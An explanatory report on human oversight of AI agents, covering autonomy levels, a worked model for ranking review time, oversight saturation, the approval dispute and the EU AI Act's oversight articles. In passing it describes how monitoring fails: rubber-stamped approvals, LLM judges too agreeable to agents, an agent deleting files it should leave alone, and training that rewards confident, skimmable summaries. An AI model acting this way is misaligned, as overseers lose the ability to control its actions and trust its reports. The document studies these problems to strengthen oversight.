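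The framework includes "liability firebreaks" to keep responsibility from becoming unclear in a long chain of delegation. At these points an agent either accepts full liability for everything below it in the chain or stops and asks the user for renewed authority. An agent has no money to pay damages, so in practice a company would have to cover them. Each request for authority takes some of the user's attention, so only a few firebreaks can require one. The framework also warns against putting people in the chain merely to take the blame for outcomes they can't control.

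*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the common protocols for agents can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy by the role left to the user. It illustrates each level with the same agent and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

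| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | They share the plan and the work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the user's views and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action |
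| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can only read its log or shut it off |

Since the model and tools are the same at every level, designers can choose autonomy separately from capability. The "user" can also be an agent, so an orchestrator might act as consultant to one subagent and approver for another. The scale can therefore help detect delegation driven by limited oversight. If an orchestrator moves the same subagents from level 3 to level 4 when its team grows, the change can't be due to better models.

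*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But the level alone is a poor measure of danger, because danger also depends on what the agent can do. A level 5 agent that can only use a calculator is harmless, but a level 4 agent may be able to make a large payment if its user carelessly approves it. Feng and colleagues identify rubber-stamping as an open problem at level 4. When users approve requests without reading them, the agent is in effect operating at level 5, even though its settings still show level 4.

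They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given setting. One test would run the agent without help, then add more help in each round until it completes enough of its tasks. This test finds the least involvement the agent needs to succeed, which may be less than it needs to be safe, because an agent could finish every task unaided and still delete files it was supposed to leave alone.

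### Spending one hour of review

A level tells an overseer how an agent should behave, not which of today's changes to read. Suppose a team's agents produce 42 changes a day, and one reviewer has 60 minutes, at a cost of $1 a minute. The expected loss that each minute of review avoids is

chance of error × loss from an error × chance of catching it ÷ minutes needed

*Risk Is Not Review Value* recommends ranking an AI's answers by much the same factors. The figures here are invented.

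| Work | Number | Chance of error | Loss | Chance of catching it | Minutes each | Loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 30 | 2% | $50 | 0.8 | 1 | $0.80 |
| Dependency updates | 10 | 5% | $1,000 | 0.6 | 5 | $6 |
| Database migrations | 2 | 3% | $50,000 | 0.7 | 15 | $70 |

A dependency update installs a new version of outside code that the product relies on, and a database migration changes how the product stores its data. Reading everything would take 110 minutes. The reviewer should start with both migrations, which take 30 minutes, and spend the other 30 minutes on six of the updates. A reviewer who started with the quickest items would get through all 30 edits and six updates, but would avoid an expected loss of only $204, compared with $2,280 for starting with the migrations.

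The reviewer leaves 30 edits and four updates unread, for different reasons. Reviewing an edit costs $1 and avoids 80 cents of loss, so the edits should go through unread even when the reviewer has time to spare. Each of the updates was worth reviewing. Reviewing all four would have cost $20 of time and avoided $120 of loss, and the reviewer skipped them only because the hour was full. A log of unreviewed changes would not show which were skipped because of this scarcity-driven delegation and which were sensibly skipped because review wasn't worth the cost.

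The team could pay for another 20 minutes of review, which would prevent losses worth six times its cost. It could also hold the four updates until tomorrow, but if every day brings the same work, the backlog will grow by 20 minutes a day. If a tool cut the review time per update from five minutes to three without missing more errors, the team could review all ten within the hour.

Most of the remaining risk is in work the reviewer has read. Because the reviewer misses three errors in ten, the two migrations still have an expected loss of $900 after review, compared with $230 for the unread edits and updates. If a tested backup reduced the damage from a failed migration to $5,000, the $900 would fall to $90, and reviewing a migration would be worth $7 a minute, barely more than reviewing an update. Making work reversible can therefore improve safety more than reviewing it again, and it also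 frees review time.

### Where the ranking fails

The calculation assumes that errors in different edits are independent, but subagents running on one model may all misread the same instruction. Suppose the 30 edits are either all correct or, with a 2 percent chance, all wrong, and that finding the fault in one lets the team fix them all. Checking one edit then takes a minute and avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × $1,500 × 0.8, or $24. A second check is worth $4.80, because it helps only if the first missed the fault, and a third is worth 96 cents. Two of the edits are now worth reading, whereas none were under the original ranking. When errors are likely to be shared, an overseer should sample every type of work before reading any one type in depth.

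Reviewers can share errors too. Two automated reviewers that each miss 30 percent of faults will together miss 9 percent if their errors are independent, but still 30 percent if they have the same blind spots. Reid and colleagues warn that a language model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the agents it evaluates, or be too agreeable towards them.

The probabilities are also guesses. It makes sense to skip reviewing the edits only if fewer than 2.5 percent of them are wrong, and telling a 2 percent error rate from a 3 percent one would take well over a thousand checked edits. Rare failures are even harder to estimate. An agent that gets 3 percent of migrations wrong has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 in a row without a fault, so even a long clean record proves little. The order is more reliable than the figures, since migrations would stay at the top even if their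 true error rate were a tenth of the estimate.

An overseer can improve the estimates by reviewing some of the work that the ranking would skip. Reading five edits instead of one update gives up $26 in avoided loss that day, which is reasonable for an occasional check on whether the edits are as safe as everyone assumes. Without such checks, the team learns about errors in unread work only when they cause trouble.

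Expected loss is the wrong basis for choosing what to review when a single loss could put the company out of business. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying $10 million of customer data that nobody can restore, and a 20-minute review would catch the error 70 percent of the time. Review avoids $3.50 of expected loss a minute, less than for a dependency update, so in the example the action would go ahead unread. But a company that could not survive the loss cannot average it out over later years. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues propose safety floors, which are checks on whole classes of task, such as financial transactions, that nobody may skip to save time. An overseer should set aside time for those checks first and rank only what is left. If the compulsory checks alone fill the hour, the remaining agents should wait or lose the permission that makes them dangerous.

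### Signs of an overloaded reviewer

The ranking also assumes that the reviewer catches as many errors at the end of the hour as at the start, but evidence on fatigue makes this doubtful. Reid and colleagues call the point where agents produce more than people can properly check "oversight saturation". It can set in long before anything visibly fails, so they advise tracking how long requests wait, how long the reviewer spends on each, how many they approve per hour, how often they overrule an agent, and how many planted errors they catch. If the reviewer approves more requests per hour but catches fewer planted errors, they have too little time for review, even if the queue is empty.

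Reid and colleagues recommend letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending people the actions that are irreversible, novel or uncertain, or that affect outsiders. Reviewers also need the power to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's tools or undo its staged changes, since someone who can only approve has little control. And people should keep making some decisions that agents could make, to preserve the skill that reviewing depends on. A busy company is most likely to drop this last recommendation, because making those decisions takes time that people are already short of.

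Approving a general-purpose agent for use is still an unsolved problem because nobody can list everything it might do. One option is to approve each of its plans separately. Another is to treat it like an apprentice and widen its duties as evidence accumulates, although Reid and colleagues note that an AI cannot be held accountable the way an apprentice can.

### The dispute over required approvals

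Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such a rule would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It considers whether people can monitor an agent and intervene to be a better test. It points out that experienced users already work this way, and that 67 percent of actions on complex tasks had some human involvement, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. Anthropic wants developers to give users a trustworthy view of what agents are doing and to train models to stop when they are unsure.

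The company sells these agents, but Simon Willison, a software developer independent of it, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also stresses that the automated alternative, Claude Code's auto mode, still misses some dangerous commands.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will stay able to intervene. They argue that people who supervise agents lose practice in the way Bainbridge described. They also warn that if developers count approvals as successes when they train the next model, approvals from tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. They don't show that this has happened. Part of their evidence on declining skills comes from people's own reports and from research on essay writing, which is a different task from supervising agents.

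They don't want people to approve everything either. They would reserve approval for consequential actions, group related changes into one review, and have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation. They would also have employers provide breaks, rotate staff and stop rewarding sheer volume. So the disagreement is mainly over whether monitoring works as people now practise it, and how much developers and employers must do to support it.

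Mitchell and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They respond that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but reading them takes attention that is already running out, and a better display can't make up for an exhausting shift. A third is that better-aligned models will need less oversight. They answer that alignment training often depends on human ratings, and overworked people give poor ones.

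Anthropic's strongest evidence against their pessimism is that experienced users interrupt more often, though interruptions show only the problems people noticed. Anthropic also acknowledges that subagents' work no longer appears as a single visible thread, which raises new questions about how users can understand and steer it. So the form of oversight Anthropic prefers is least certain when an orchestrator is in charge.

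The case against approving everything is much stronger than the case that monitoring is enough. Regulators could apply Anthropic's own test by requiring companies to show, with planted errors, that their overseers notice and intervene. Slowing reviews down can also be worthwhile if reviewers do it selectively. In the worked example, if writing down an independent judgment adds five minutes to each migration review, the reviewer has to skip two more updates and gives up $60 of avoided loss. That is worthwhile if it raises the chance of catching a bad migration from 70 percent to more than 72 percent, but it would waste time on small edits.

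### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act leaves room for either view. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As quoted in *Regulating AI Agents*, it requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
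- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Overseers must also be able to remain alert to automation bias, as Mitchell and colleagues note. None of this requires a person to approve each action, and the article doesn't limit how many agents one person may supervise. An overseer with thirty seconds for each decision could hardly meet the standard of effective oversight, but the Act sets no minimum time per decision.

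The duties cover only high-risk systems, such as safety components of certain regulated products and systems that decide who gets access to education. An agent that edits a shop's website would probably not be covered. Article 26 requires companies that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend it if certain risks arise. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises a gap between the two articles, because providers must specify oversight measures but the Act does not clearly oblige the companies using the system to carry them out.

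The law also assumes a kind of control that may not be possible with agents. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has foreseen what should trigger it. Stopping an agent can't recall a payment it has already made, and reversing its work requires a safe state to return to.

After the 2026 postponement, these obligations for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A key reason for the delay was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.
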